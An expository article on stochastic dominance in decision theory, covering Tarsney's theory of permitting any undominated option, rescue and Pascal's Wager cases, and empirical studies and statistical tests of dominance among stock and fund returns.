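# Incompleteness of stochastic dominance and how agents should choose among undominated options

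## What stochastic dominance ranks and what it leaves open

Economists, statisticians and philosophers use stochastic dominance to compare risky options when they know the odds but do not know, or do not want to assume, how the person choosing feels about risk. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some level. Nearly everyone who studies rational choice agrees that a sensible agent turns down a dominated option. But dominance often ranks neither option above the other, because each gives a better chance of reaching some levels of payoff. How an agent should choose among undominated options is a much harder question, and people who agree about dominance disagree about the answer.

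### Prospects, curves and two coin tickets

An option's *prospect* is the probability distribution over its possible payoffs. Payoffs can be dollars, lives saved or any other quantity of which more is better. A prospect's *cumulative distribution function*, F, contains the same information in a different form. F(x) is the probability of getting x or less. If an option has only a few possible payoffs, the graph of F is a staircase from 0 to 1, and the step at each payoff is as high as that payoff's probability. Lower curves are better, since a small F(x) means a small risk of getting x or less.

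Option A stochastically dominates option B if F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x, and F_A(x) < F_B(x) for at least one x. This relation's full name is *first-order* stochastic dominance. Higher-order relations rank more pairs of options by assuming something about the agent's attitude to risk.

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) illustrates stochastic dominance with a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, while the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise.

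| Chance of winning at least | $0 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails ticket | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket matches the Heads ticket in two columns and beats it in the last, so it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket. But if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays nothing and the Heads ticket pays a dollar. The Tails ticket therefore lacks a stronger property, *statewise dominance*, which requires an option to do at least as well as the alternative in every possible state and better in some state. Stochastic dominance depends only on the probability of each payoff, not on which states produce it.

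### Unanimity, and how it breaks down

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under risk, assigns each payoff a number, its utility, and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Utility need not be proportional to the good in question, and could in principle be any increasing function of, say, total welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. An agent is risk-averse if this function flattens as the good increases and risk-seeking if it steepens. The theory by itself does not favour either attitude.

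It is a well-known theorem that one option dominates another exactly when it gives at least as much expected utility to every agent who prefers more to less, whatever the agent's utility function, and gives more to some such agent. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) state the "at least as much" part in *Betting on Bets* for all increasing utility functions under which the expectations exist. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020) state in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if the dominance is strict, every agent whose utility strictly increases with payoff does strictly better.

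One option dominates another only if every agent who prefers more to less would prefer it, including very risk-averse and very risk-seeking agents. When the two cumulative curves cross, some of these agents disagree, so neither option dominates. Suppose A gives the better chance of reaching some level x, and B gives the better chance of reaching another level y. An agent who cares almost only about reaching x has a utility close to 0 below x and close to 1 from x upwards, with a slight slope everywhere so that more is always better. This agent's expected utility is very nearly its probability of reaching x, so it prefers A. A second agent, who cares about y in the same way, prefers B.

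Two distributions can cross only if there are at least three payoff levels. The following example adds dollar amounts to a pair of distributions from Fried (2019), *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*. Let the *three-way lottery* pay $0, $1 or $2 with probability one third each, and let the *coin flip* pay $0 or $2 with probability one half each. The lottery is more likely to pay at least $1 (two thirds against one half), but the coin flip is more likely to pay $2 (one half against one third), so neither dominates the other. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $2 at 1, and write t for the utility of $1. The lottery then has expected utility (1 + t)/3 and the coin flip has 1/2, so the lottery is better exactly when t is greater than 1/2. If an agent prefers more money to less, t lies between 0 and 1, but it could be on either side of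 1/2.

A higher average payoff does not guarantee dominance. Both prospects above have an average payoff of $1. Raising the coin flip's top prize to $100 would raise its average to $50, but it still would not dominate, because it would still give the smaller chance of getting at least $1. Dominance does imply an average at least as high, as Arnold and colleagues note. Adding comparisons of variance, or of any other finite list of such summary figures, would not guarantee dominance either. In Tarsney's *rescue case*, which has the same structure with higher stakes, saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 does not dominate saving 10 lives with probability 0.51.

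Fried calculated how often the curves of two randomly drawn prospects cross, treating every distribution over a fixed set of payoff levels as equally likely. With k levels, the probability that one prospect dominates the other is 2/k. That probability is 1 with two levels, 2/3 with three, 1/5 with ten, and 1/50 with a hundred. Real menus are not random draws, so these figures don't predict whether dominance will rank a particular pair of drugs or pension funds. But the reason the probability falls is not limited to random draws. To dominate, a prospect must be at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed every payoff level, so each additional level adds another way for dominance to fail.

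### Forbidding the dominated, permitting the rest

Two different claims about rational choice use this relation. The *prohibition* is that an agent may not choose an option that another available option dominates. The *permission* is that an agent may choose any undominated option, meaning one that no other available option dominates.

Tarsney calls the prohibition "almost entirely uncontroversial" and gives two arguments for it. The first uses the coin tickets. Swapping the faces on the Tails ticket, so that it pays its $2 on heads, leaves its prospect unchanged, but it now does at least as well as the Heads ticket however the coin lands. With a fine enough division of the world into equally likely states, the same reshuffling works for any case of stochastic dominance. So anyone who rejects statewise dominated options and thinks that only the chances of the payoffs matter must also reject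 stochastically dominated options. The second argument, which is less formal, is that the dominating option is at least as likely to reach any level of payoff someone might cite in favour of the dominated option, so there is nothing to cite as a reason for choosing the dominated one.

The main rivals of expected utility theory also prohibit choosing stochastically dominated options. Rank-dependent utility and risk-weighted utility do so even though they let an agent weigh good and bad outcomes in ways that expected utility theory rules out. The first version of prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people actually choose, allowed violations, and Tarsney reports that its successor replaced it largely for that reason. Some philosophers have challenged the prohibition, but their objections apply only to gambles without a finite expected value or to payoffs that cannot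 be compared with one another.

Under what Tarsney calls the *stochastic dominance theory of rational choice*, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. The theory therefore permits every undominated option as well as prohibiting dominated ones. Tarsney describes the view as "radically revisionary". The only earlier advocate Tarsney could name was the economist Charles Manski, who in 2011 wavered between it and a still looser view that rules out only statewise dominated options. The theory is a *permissive rule*, meaning that it often allows more than one option without implying that they are equally good.

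Stochastic dominance rules out dominated options, but it doesn't follow that every undominated option is permissible. Arnold and colleagues built statistical tests for whether a new option has any upside over an existing one, meaning that the existing option does not dominate it. Their examples include a developer piloting a new subscription plan and a regulator looking at a new drug. A positive result makes the new option a contender, but it isn't enough reason for a regulator to approve a drug, since a drug that completely cures slightly more people and kills many others also has an upside.

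For any single pair of options, however, the stochastic dominance theory permits no more than expected utility theory does when the utility function is left open. Tarsney points out that, for a fixed ordering of payoffs, an agent can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory while preferring A to B if and only if B does not dominate A. The two theories differ over combinations of choices. If an expected utility maximizer prefers the three-way lottery to the coin flip, then t is greater than 1/2 for that agent, so it must also prefer a certain dollar to the coin flip. Under the stochastic dominance theory, an agent may choose the lottery over the coin flip and then the coin flip over the certain dollar, since neither option in either pair dominates the other. Expected utility theory lets agents differ as much as they like in their attitudes to risk but requires each agent to keep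 the same attitude across choices, while the stochastic dominance theory has no such requirement.

People who accept the prohibition on choosing dominated options can still disagree about what else, if anything, constrains a choice among undominated ones. One could require a particular utility function, rule out extreme attitudes to risk, or ask only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another, but the stochastic dominance theory adds none of these constraints.

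### Background uncertainty

Tarsney's case for the permission rests on the fact that uncertainty unrelated to a choice can create dominance where there was none. *Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about value that is independent of the choice and adds to the payoff of every option, as when someone picks an investment without knowing what the rest of their savings will be worth. Without it, a gamble that saves two lives with probability 0.5 and otherwise causes one death neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. With an uncertain background, the gamble lifts the total to some level x if it saves two lives and the background is below x by no more than two. It drops the total below x if it costs a life and the background equals x or exceeds it by less than one. The first range is twice as wide, so if the background probability is spread out evenly enough, the gamble improves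 the chance of reaching every total and therefore dominates. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved that when two options have finite averages and one average is higher, some independent background makes that option dominate. In general that background must be unbounded and have thick tails, meaning that extreme values are not too improbable, so a normal distribution is not enough. But the background need not be enormous. In a draft of *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) kept the 0.5 chance of a death, let the chance of saving two lives vary, and assumed a thick-tailed background with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 500 lives. The gamble has the higher average once the chance of saving two lives passes 0.25, and it dominates once that chance passes roughly 0.25226. Much more background uncertainty is necessary when an option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of a vast payoff, and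 an agent who cares only about what its own choice brings about has none. When background uncertainty is missing or too small, the agent still has to choose between options that stochastic dominance does not rank.

### Gaps and ties

An agent can lack a preference between two options in more than one way, and the difference affects what it may do next. *Indifference* means ranking two options as equally good, so any improvement to one makes it preferred. A *preferential gap* means having neither a preference nor indifference between two options, so a small improvement to one may not make it preferred. Preferences are *incomplete* if they contain at least one preferential gap. A *completion* of incomplete preferences is a full ranking that keeps every preference they contain and fills the gaps.

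An agent whose preferences match stochastic dominance exactly neither prefers one of the three-way lottery and the coin flip to the other nor is indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent, adding a cent to both outcomes of the coin flip would make the agent prefer it, but the curves still cross, so neither option dominates. Each strictly increasing utility function gives one completion of these preferences. The completed preferences favor the lottery if t is 0.6 and the coin flip if t is 0.4, and the agent is indifferent if t is 0.5. By the unanimity theorem, the preferences shared by all these completions are exactly the dominance ranking.

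But an agent may still have a preference between two options that stochastic dominance leaves unranked. Someone who has always valued one dollar at more than half the value of two can follow the stochastic dominance theory fully and still firmly prefer the lottery, even though the theory also permits choosing the coin flip. Another agent may follow the same theory but have no preferences beyond those dominance implies. That agent has only the theory to guide the choice, and the theory permits either option.

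## Saving ten lives or a thousand: stochastic dominance as the whole theory of choice

A rescuer can try to save 1,000 people, with a 0.5 probability of success, or a different group of ten, with a 0.51 probability. A failed attempt saves nobody. Only the number of lives saved matters, and every life counts equally. Most people would readily try to save the thousand, since the chance of success is only one percentage point lower and success would save a hundred times as many people. The stochastic dominance theory of rational choice permits either attempt.

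| Attempt | Chance of saving at least 1 to 10 | Chance of saving at least 11 to 1,000 | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thousand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| The ten | 0.51 | 0 | 5.1 |

For every number from 11 to 1,000, the attempt to save the thousand has a much higher chance of saving at least that many people. For every number from one to ten, its chance is lower by 0.01, which is enough to prevent dominance. The attempt to save the ten has no chance of saving more than ten people, so it doesn't dominate either.

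Tarsney gives two cases. In the 2019 draft's version of the first, one option saves one life for sure and the other saves three lives with probability 0.5 (the 2020 version changes the three to ten). In the second, one option saves 1,000 lives for sure and the other saves 1,001 with probability 0.01. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the options in either case, so the theory permits a rescuer to give up saving 1,000 people for sure in exchange for a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001.

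Some of these permissions are stranger than others. Plenty of sensible people would take the one certain life over an even chance of three. So would an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of the number saved, because the certain life has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of only about 0.87. Choosing the ten over the thousand requires a much odder utility function, on which the extra 990 lives add less than 2 percent to the value of the first ten. To prefer the 1 percent chance of 1,001, the rescuer must value the last life at more than 99 times the first thousand combined.

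Tarsney accepts that this is a problem. When only lives matter and all of them matter equally, he writes, a complete theory of choice should tell us to try to save the thousand. Some decision theorists would leave attitudes to risk to ethics, but Tarsney thinks some theory has to address them, "wherever we place it on the disciplinary org chart". *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls the proposal to replace expected value with stochastic dominance "absurd", because it leaves options unranked when neither dominates the other. It keeps dominance only as a backup for cases in which expected values fail.

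### Expected utility theory permits the same choices

One reply is that expected utility theory, with the utility function left open, is no stricter than stochastic dominance about any single pair of options, so it also permits the rescuer to try to save the ten. It only adds a consistency requirement, under which anyone who tries to save the ten at these odds must also prefer saving ten lives for certain to a 98 percent chance of saving a thousand.

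But an agent can be consistent, in the sense of satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, and still make the worst choice in every one of these cases. Suppose the agent's utility function jumps at the first life saved, stays almost flat up to 1,000 and jumps again at 1,001. It always increases with the number of lives saved, and it favours the one certain life, the attempt to save the ten and the 1 percent chance of saving 1,001. The reply therefore shows that expected utility theory also permits these choices, but not that going for the ten is reasonable.

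A stricter view does condemn it, holding that agents should maximize the expected number of lives saved rather than the expected utility of that number. The traditional argument for this view is that over an endless series of independent choices, the policy with the higher average is virtually certain to save more lives. Tarsney reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an endless series.

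Zhao gives a newer argument, based on series of choices, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Zhao treats each decision as part of a larger series and argues that, unless they are extremely risk-averse, agents would want the option with the highest average chosen every time in that series. Zhao concludes that this preference should guide the single choice too. For example, in ten independent rescue cases, going for the ten every time saves at most 100 people, while going for the thousand every time saves at least 1,000 unless all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

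Even so, always going for the thousand does not stochastically dominate always going for the ten, because it has a higher chance of saving nobody (about 0.098 percent, against about 0.080 percent). The gap shrinks as the series gets longer but never closes, so repetition alone never produces dominance. The stochastic dominance theory therefore still permits always going for the ten in exactly the case Zhao excepts, that of the most risk-averse agents.

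### Methuselah's box

Tarsney replies that the permission is real but hardly anyone is in a position to use it. He imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, facing the only choice he will ever make. Methuselah can have 100 years of happy life for sure, or 1,500 years with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. The gamble gives him 150 years on average. Tarsney finds it obvious that Methuselah may choose either, since there is no long run to appeal to and the axioms of expected utility theory don't settle which he should choose.

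Tarsney then adds a box that produces a random number after Methuselah chooses. Methuselah receives that many extra years of happy life, or of unhappy life if the number is negative. In the 2019 draft, the number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has far thicker tails, and this scale means that half of the draws fall between −10,000 and 10,000.

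The comparison works as it did for the gamble on two lives. If Methuselah's gamble pays off, it can lift him to any given total from up to 1,500 years below it, while the sure option can do so from up to 100 years below. The gamble's range is fifteen times as wide and it pays off one time in ten, so if the box's numbers were spread evenly, the gamble would be one and a half times as likely to bring him up to that total. The numbers aren't spread perfectly evenly, but the distribution is so wide that its density varies by at most about 16 percent across 1,500 years, which is too little to cancel the advantage. The gamble therefore dominates the sure option.

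The box also removes the best reason for choosing the sure option, which is that it would otherwise guarantee Methuselah at least 100 happy years. With the box, the sure option gives him a 50 percent chance of at least 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him about a 50.16 percent chance. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total he might care about.

Tarsney extends the argument to a utilitarian, Alice, who can either do good worth 100 happy years for sure or take a 0.1 chance of doing good worth 1,500. Alice is as unsure about the total welfare in the universe as Methuselah is about his box. A utilitarian doesn't care whose welfare it is or where it occurs, so Tarsney concludes that Alice has the same decisive reason to gamble.

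The rescue case needs much less uncertainty than this. The attempt to save the thousand determines whether the total reaches x only if it succeeds and the background falls short of x by 1,000 lives or less. For the attempt to save the ten, the shortfall must be ten or less. The attempt to save the ten can give a higher chance of reaching x only if about 98 percent of the probability of a shortfall of 1,000 or less is on shortfalls of ten or less. Background uncertainty doesn't have to be large to prevent that at every x.

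The table below applies the same arithmetic to all three pairs, using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. These tails are about the thinnest for which Tarsney's argument works. The last column shows how wide the middle 95 percent of the background must be before the option with the higher average dominates.

| Higher average | Alternative | Background range needed |
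|---|---|---|
| 3 lives with probability 0.5 | 1 life for sure | about ±6.2 lives |
| 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 | 10 lives with probability 0.51 | about ±7.6 lives |
| 1,000 lives for sure | 1,001 lives with probability 0.01 | about ±0.7 lives |

So a rescuer must go for the thousand if she cares about the total number of lives and her uncertainty about the rest of that total has this shape and extends to eight lives either way. Tarsney thinks our actual uncertainty about the value in the universe is vastly greater. Nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings with welfare it contains, and he estimates that the middle half of the distribution spans at least the value of a billion lives.

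### Who may still go for the ten

The reply works only for agents with the right kind of background uncertainty. It doesn't work for a rescuer who cares only about the results of this one attempt. Few moral theories recommend such a narrow concern, but many people consider only what they themselves will bring about when they make a decision.

Other agents have a background with a lower limit. Suppose a mayor cares only about how many people in the town survive a flood, which can't be less than zero, and thinks it possible that nobody will survive without help. Either rescue would ensure at least ten survivors if it succeeded, but the attempt to save ten is more likely to succeed. It therefore gives a better chance of at least one survivor, however uncertain the mayor is about the upper end of the range. Tarsney suggests that even people with narrow concerns should have an unbounded background,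 because we should give zero probability only to what is impossible in principle or directly contradicted by observation. That may apply to a mayor who cares about the town's total welfare, which could be negative, but not to one who cares only about the number of survivors, because a negative number is impossible in principle.

Thin tails have a similar effect. If the background follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, trying to save the thousand still fails to dominate, but only because of totals nearly 400 standard deviations below the mean. No one would care about a difference that far out, but a strict dominance rule still counts it. The violation ratio used in a later case offers a way to tolerate such exceptions. Tarsney has a good answer for most real people. Someone who gives even a little credence to a thicker-tailed distribution ends up with thick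 tails overall, so only an agent who is certain of thin tails keeps them.

The background must also be independent of the choice, which is doubtful when the same open question affects both. Someone unsure whether insects have welfare is unsure both how much value the world contains and how much good a project to protect insects would do. These two uncertainties are correlated, so the calculation above no longer applies.

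On Tarsney's reply, agents without suitable background uncertainty may still choose to try to save the ten. He supports this with the intuition about Methuselah, but Methuselah's options are much closer to each other than the two rescue attempts are. His gamble has an average one and a half times as high as the sure option, and the sure option guarantees him a century of life. Trying to save the thousand has an average 98 times as high as trying to save the ten, and neither attempt guarantees anything. If a lone Methuselah had to choose between a 0.5 chance of 1,000 happy years and a 0.51 chance of ten, it would be far less obvious that he could reasonably choose the ten.

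The explanation also makes the choice depend on something that seems irrelevant. Two rescuers could face the same people and the same odds, and one would have to go for the thousand while the other could go for the ten, because they differ about the welfare of beings in distant galaxies. Tarsney admits that this is counterintuitive, and Methuselah's box makes it easier to see how background uncertainty can add a reason. But although the reply gives the right verdict for nearly everyone, it misses the ordinary reason for going for the thousand, which is that 990 more people might live and which doesn't seem to depend on the galaxies.

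### Wagers and infinite prizes

Tarsney accepts these drawbacks partly because dominance handles Pascal's Wager and the St. Petersburg game better than expected value does. Pascal's Wager sets a small chance of an infinite reward against an ordinary finite good. In the St. Petersburg game, a ticket pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the ticket's expected value, which is therefore infinite. The table compares the verdicts of dominance and expected value before background uncertainty is added.

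| Choice | Maximizing expected value | Stochastic dominance theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for sure, or 9 with a 0.01 chance of an infinite payoff instead | Take the wager | Either |
| 10 with a 0.01 chance of an infinite payoff instead, or with a 0.1 chance | Equally good | Take the larger chance |
| 100 for sure, or a St. Petersburg ticket | Take the ticket | Either |
| A St. Petersburg ticket, or one that pays 1 more whatever happens | Equally good | Take the better ticket |

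Expected value goes wrong in two ways here. It treats all infinite averages as equal, so it doesn't count a tenfold increase in the chance of heaven, or an extra unit on every prize, as an improvement. It also ranks an infinite average above any finite good, so it requires paying any finite price for a St. Petersburg ticket, even though the ticket has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than 100. Expected value is undefined for an option with some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite punishment, but dominance can still favour an option that makes the reward more likely and the punishment less likely. Tarsney makes similar points about options whose payoffs are incomparable, such as the sweetened boxes in a later case.

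Not all of these gains support the stochastic dominance theory. Taking the larger chance of heaven and the better ticket follows from the prohibition on dominated options, which someone can accept without accepting the permission to choose any undominated option. The backup role that *Infinite Ethics 101* proposes for stochastic dominance is enough to secure those choices. Only the freedom to refuse the wager and the ticket requires giving up expected value, and that freedom comes with permission to go for the ten.

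The backup might be needed often, though. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence about the future supports a probability distribution that resembles a Cauchy distribution or the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game whose average is undefined. If Wilkinson is right, the problem arises for ordinary decisions too. Methuselah's Cauchy box already leaves both of his options without an expected total, while dominance still ranks them. Wilkinson proposes a new extension of expected value theory to handle such distributions.

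### Refusing long shots and still saving the thousand

Background uncertainty can remove one of the two freedoms and leave the other. With a Laplace background whose 95 percent range is ±500 lives, an agent must go for the thousand in the rescue case. But the agent may still save ten lives for certain rather than take any gamble with less than about a 5.8 percent chance of success, however many lives it might save.

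Tarsney's calculations for a different gamble with the same background show that the rule constrains choice less as the chance of the large benefit shrinks. The gamble has a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a small chance of saving 2,000 lives. On average, it does better than doing nothing once the chance of saving the 2,000 exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only once that chance exceeds about 0.0030, twelve times as high.

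The more background uncertainty there is, the fewer long shots an agent may refuse. If the middle half of the background distribution is a billion lives wide, an agent may choose to save ten lives for certain over a gamble only if the gamble's chance of success is below roughly one in a hundred million. Tarsney thinks the more serious intuitive worry is that his theory requires agents to take too many long shots, rather than too few. He is willing to accept this because he finds the case against choosing a dominated option much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

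A bounded utility function can also separate the freedoms. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines bounded value functions and departures from risk neutrality as responses to the same problem in decisions under moral uncertainty, where tiny chances of enormous value could determine every choice. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises almost in proportion to n at first and never reaches 1. An agent with this utility function strongly prefers to try for the thousand in the rescue case, but prefers saving ten lives for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^52. This approach needs no assumptions about distant galaxies, but it does need a justification for using 1,000,000 in the formula.

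Neither approach solves the rescue case at every scale. Given a choice between a 0.51 chance of saving ten billion lives and a 0.5 chance of saving a trillion, the same agent prefers the smaller rescue, because its utility at ten billion is already so close to its upper bound. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two options when the middle half of a Laplace background spans a billion lives.

There is a general reason for this. Suppose a theory always requires an agent to accept a 2 percent cut in its probability of success to save a hundred times as many lives. An agent that starts with a 0.51 chance of saving ten lives and makes a thousand such trades ends up with about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^2001. If the agent prefers each new gamble to the one before and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to the first. A theory with transitive preferences that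 lets agents refuse such long shots must therefore stop requiring the trade at some point.

That point can lie far above a thousand lives, so an agent can be free to refuse long shots without being free to choose the ten. The two approaches differ beyond that point. Between the ten billion and the trillion, the bounded utility function requires the agent to choose the smaller rescue, while the stochastic dominance theory lets it choose either.

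## Historical stock and fund returns: how many options the rule eliminates

Unlike the rescuer, who had two options with known odds, an investor choosing among shares or funds has hundreds of options and must estimate their odds, usually from past returns. The simplest method treats every recorded month as equally likely to recur, so 60 monthly returns become a prospect whose curve has 60 steps of height 1/60. Around 1970, economists began to apply dominance rules to such records and count the undominated options, which they call the *efficient set*.

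In *The Empirical Studies*, Levy judges a dominance rule by how little it assumes about investors and how many options it eliminates. First-order dominance does best on the first criterion because it assumes only that more money is never worse. But Levy expects it to be ineffective, because the efficient set, the options left undominated, may not be much smaller than the original set.

### The early counts

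Most published counts are for rules that assume more than first-order dominance does. Second-order dominance ranks two options when all risk-averse investors agree on which is better. Third-order dominance requires agreement only among risk-averse investors who would also rather have a given risk attached to their good outcomes than to their bad ones. The mean-variance rule, the standard tool of portfolio theory, rejects an option if another has at least as high an average return and no more variance, and is better on at least one of the two.

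Porter and Gaumnitz compared these rules on real returns in *Stochastic Dominance vs. Mean-Variance Portfolio Analysis* (1972). Cochran's survey for agricultural economists, *Stochastic Dominance*, gives their counts for a list of 893 stocks.

| Rule | Stocks left | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order dominance | 40 | 95.5% |
| Third-order dominance | 31 | 96.5% |
| Mean-variance | 39 | 95.6% |

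The stochastic dominance theory of rational choice uses the first-order rule, which eliminates fewer stocks than these rules do. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so the first-order efficient set contains all 40 stocks in the top row and probably many more. On that theory, an investor who had to pick one stock could pick any of them.

Second-order dominance and the mean-variance rule left almost the same number of stocks, but only 24 stocks survived both, because each rule can eliminate assets that the other keeps. The mean-variance rule keeps an asset that returns 1 percent for certain when the alternative returns 2 or 3 percent, because the certain return has less variance, although every investor who prefers more to less would reject it. The most significant difference that Porter and Gaumnitz found was that second-order dominance removed some mean-variance efficient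 portfolios of this kind, with low averages and low variances. The mean-variance rule can also reject an asset that some investors would choose. Suppose one asset returns 1 percent with probability 0.9 and 11 percent otherwise, and another returns 0 or 4 percent with equal probability. Both average 2 percent, and the mean-variance rule rejects the first because its variance is higher. Second-order dominance keeps it, because a very cautious investor would prefer its higher worst return.

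Cochran reports that Levy and Sarnat found a similar pattern among mutual funds in 1970. Porter's *An Empirical Comparison of Stochastic Dominance and Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice Criteria* (1973) used monthly and quarterly returns from the same data. Depending on the procedure, between 28 and 83 percent of a second- or third-order efficient set was also mean-variance efficient. Malavasi (2021) found that mean-variance efficient portfolios are typically not the best choice for any risk-averse investor who prefers more to less.

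Cochran also describes a 1984 comparison in which King and Robison found the first-order rule ineffective at telling the alternatives apart. Second-order dominance and the mean-variance rule left identical efficient sets.

### How often one record dominates another by chance

These counts need a benchmark, because one record can dominate another even if neither asset is better. Suppose two funds each have n recorded returns, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Call one fund's returns X's and the other's Y's, and sort all 2n from highest to lowest. Ties have probability zero, and every order of n X's and n Y's is equally likely. The X record dominates exactly when, as we count down the list, the Y's never outnumber the X's, because the X fund then has at least as many returns at or above every level.

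The *ballot argument*, named after the problem of how often one candidate stays ahead throughout a vote count, gives the probability. In any order where the Y's outnumber the X's at some point, there is a first place where they lead by one. The letters after that place contain one more X than Y. Changing each later X to a Y and each later Y to an X gives a new order with n + 1 Y's and n − 1 X's.

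Every order with n + 1 Y's and n − 1 X's comes from exactly one original order in this way, since the Y's must take the lead somewhere and changing the later letters back restores the original. So the number of orders in which X fails to dominate is the number of ways to place n + 1 Y's in 2n positions:

C(2n, n + 1) = [n/(n + 1)] × C(2n, n)

There are C(2n, n) possible orders, so X fails to dominate Y with probability n/(n + 1) and dominates it with probability 1/(n + 1). The same holds for Y, and they cannot both dominate, so the chance that one record dominates the other is **2/(n + 1)**.

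With one return each, the formula gives 1, which is right because the higher return always dominates. With two returns each, there are six possible orders from highest to lowest: XXYY, XYXY, XYYX, YYXX, YXYX and YXXY. X dominates in the first two and Y in the fourth and fifth, while the curves cross in XYYX and YXXY. One option therefore dominates in four of the six orders, or 2/3, which matches the formula. The chance that one dominates the other is 8 percent for 24 monthly returns each and 2/61, or about 3.3 percent, for 60.

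Fried's result for random prospects, a 2/k chance of dominance with k payoff levels, is the same theorem with n = k − 1. Drawing a random prospect over k levels is equivalent to picking k − 1 random points between 0 and 1, sorting them, and using them as the heights of its cumulative distribution curve. Comparing two such prospects is therefore the same as comparing two samples of k − 1 points.

The benchmark covers only first-order dominance. Second-order dominance arises by chance more often because its conditions are weaker. For instance, if the returns rank XYYX from lowest to highest, Y's worst return is better than X's. If Y's two returns also have the higher total, every risk-averse investor prefers Y's record. With two returns each from a symmetric distribution, counting such cases raises the chance that one record dominates the other from 2/3 to 5/6.

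Independence matters too, since most shares rise and fall with the market. Suppose two funds track the same index so closely that their small differences never change which month was best, second best and so on. One fund's record dominates only if it was ahead in every month. If each month is a fair coin toss, the chance that either fund dominates the other over n months is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is negligible for 60 months. Dominance between two such funds would be much stronger evidence of a real difference than dominance between two unrelated ones.

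### False dominance and missed dominance

Even a 3 percent error rate produces many errors on a long list, because each option is compared with many others. If 893 stocks had identical return distributions and independent 60-month records, each rival's record would dominate a given stock's with probability 1/61. With 892 rivals, the average stock would have almost 15 false dominators. An analyst could eliminate much of the list even though no stock was worse than any other.

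Sampling error also hides real dominance. Suppose fund A's true distribution is the same as fund B's but shifted up by a hundredth of a percentage point. A dominates B by the first-order rule, but the chance that A's 60-month record dominates B's by that rule is barely above 1/61. If A has the worst month in the two records, its record can't dominate B's by the first-, second- or third-order rule, however well A did in the other 59 months.

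More data can make this worse. Cochran describes simulations in which Kroll and Levy drew samples of between 5 and 100 returns from known distributions. As sample size grew, the share of correct rankings rose for second- and third-order dominance, but the rate of missed rankings rose for first-order dominance. This fits the benchmark, because a longer record has more places where two nearly equal curves can cross. Cochran also reports a study by Anaman and Boggess of marketing strategies for farmers in North Florida, in which samples of fewer than 100 observations led to incorrect rankings. Farmers used some of the rejected strategies.

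Levy and Hanoch (1970), in *Relative Effectiveness of Efficiency Criteria for Portfolio Selection*, set the problem aside by assuming that investors know the return distributions completely. Ang, Chua and Desai (1980), in a larger study, *Efficient Portfolios versus Efficient Market*, showed how much that assumption can conceal. They used New York Stock Exchange returns from 1926 to 1965 to build 1,395 portfolios that looked efficient on past data, then compared each portfolio's returns in the following period, usually two years, with those of the whole market. By second-order dominance, 633 portfolios did better than the market, 653 did worse and 109 did equally well. The rule ranked 92 percent of the portfolios above or below the market, which makes it look very decisive.

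But the rankings didn't last. In 1944–45 all 75 portfolios beat the market, in 1946–47 all 75 lost to it, in 1948–49 all 75 won again, and in 1950–51 all 74 lost. The portfolios in each group came from the same list of stocks and faced the same market, so 75 wins in one period are much weaker evidence than 75 independent wins would be. Ang and colleagues also followed each portfolio through a second period. Only 254 of the 1,395 beat the market in both periods or beat it in one and equalled it in the other. They acknowledge that they had no test of statistical significance for these dominance rankings. They also judged each portfolio by its average return given its exposure to market movements. That measure does have margins of error, and no portfolio differed significantly from the market on it.

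In 1983 Stein and Pfaffenberger concluded that there was no good way to test for dominance with small or moderate samples, and Cochran reports that they proposed a moratorium until someone found one. A year later, with Kumar, they suggested a way to identify false first-order dominance when both samples come from the same distribution, as in the ballot benchmark.

Modern tests check whether a crossing between two estimated curves is larger than chance would explain. Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2005), in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance*, start from the hypothesis that A dominates B and measure the largest gap where A's estimated curve lies above B's. They estimate how large a gap chance alone tends to produce by repeating the calculation on many shorter stretches of the same record and adjusting for the difference in length. Each stretch keeps the months in order and the two assets'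 returns for each month together, so the method allows for correlation between the assets and from one month to the next. They reject dominance only if the gap in the full record is unusually large, so one extreme month does not necessarily overturn a ranking.

Failing to reject dominance does not establish it. On a short record, a test may reject neither "A dominates B" nor "B dominates A". To show that A dominates B, a researcher has to reject the opposite hypothesis, that A does not dominate B. This is difficult in the tails. Above the highest return in either record, both estimated cumulative distribution functions equal 1, so the data don't favour either asset there. In practice, a researcher can hope to establish dominance only over a middle range of returns, but the theory requires it over the whole range.

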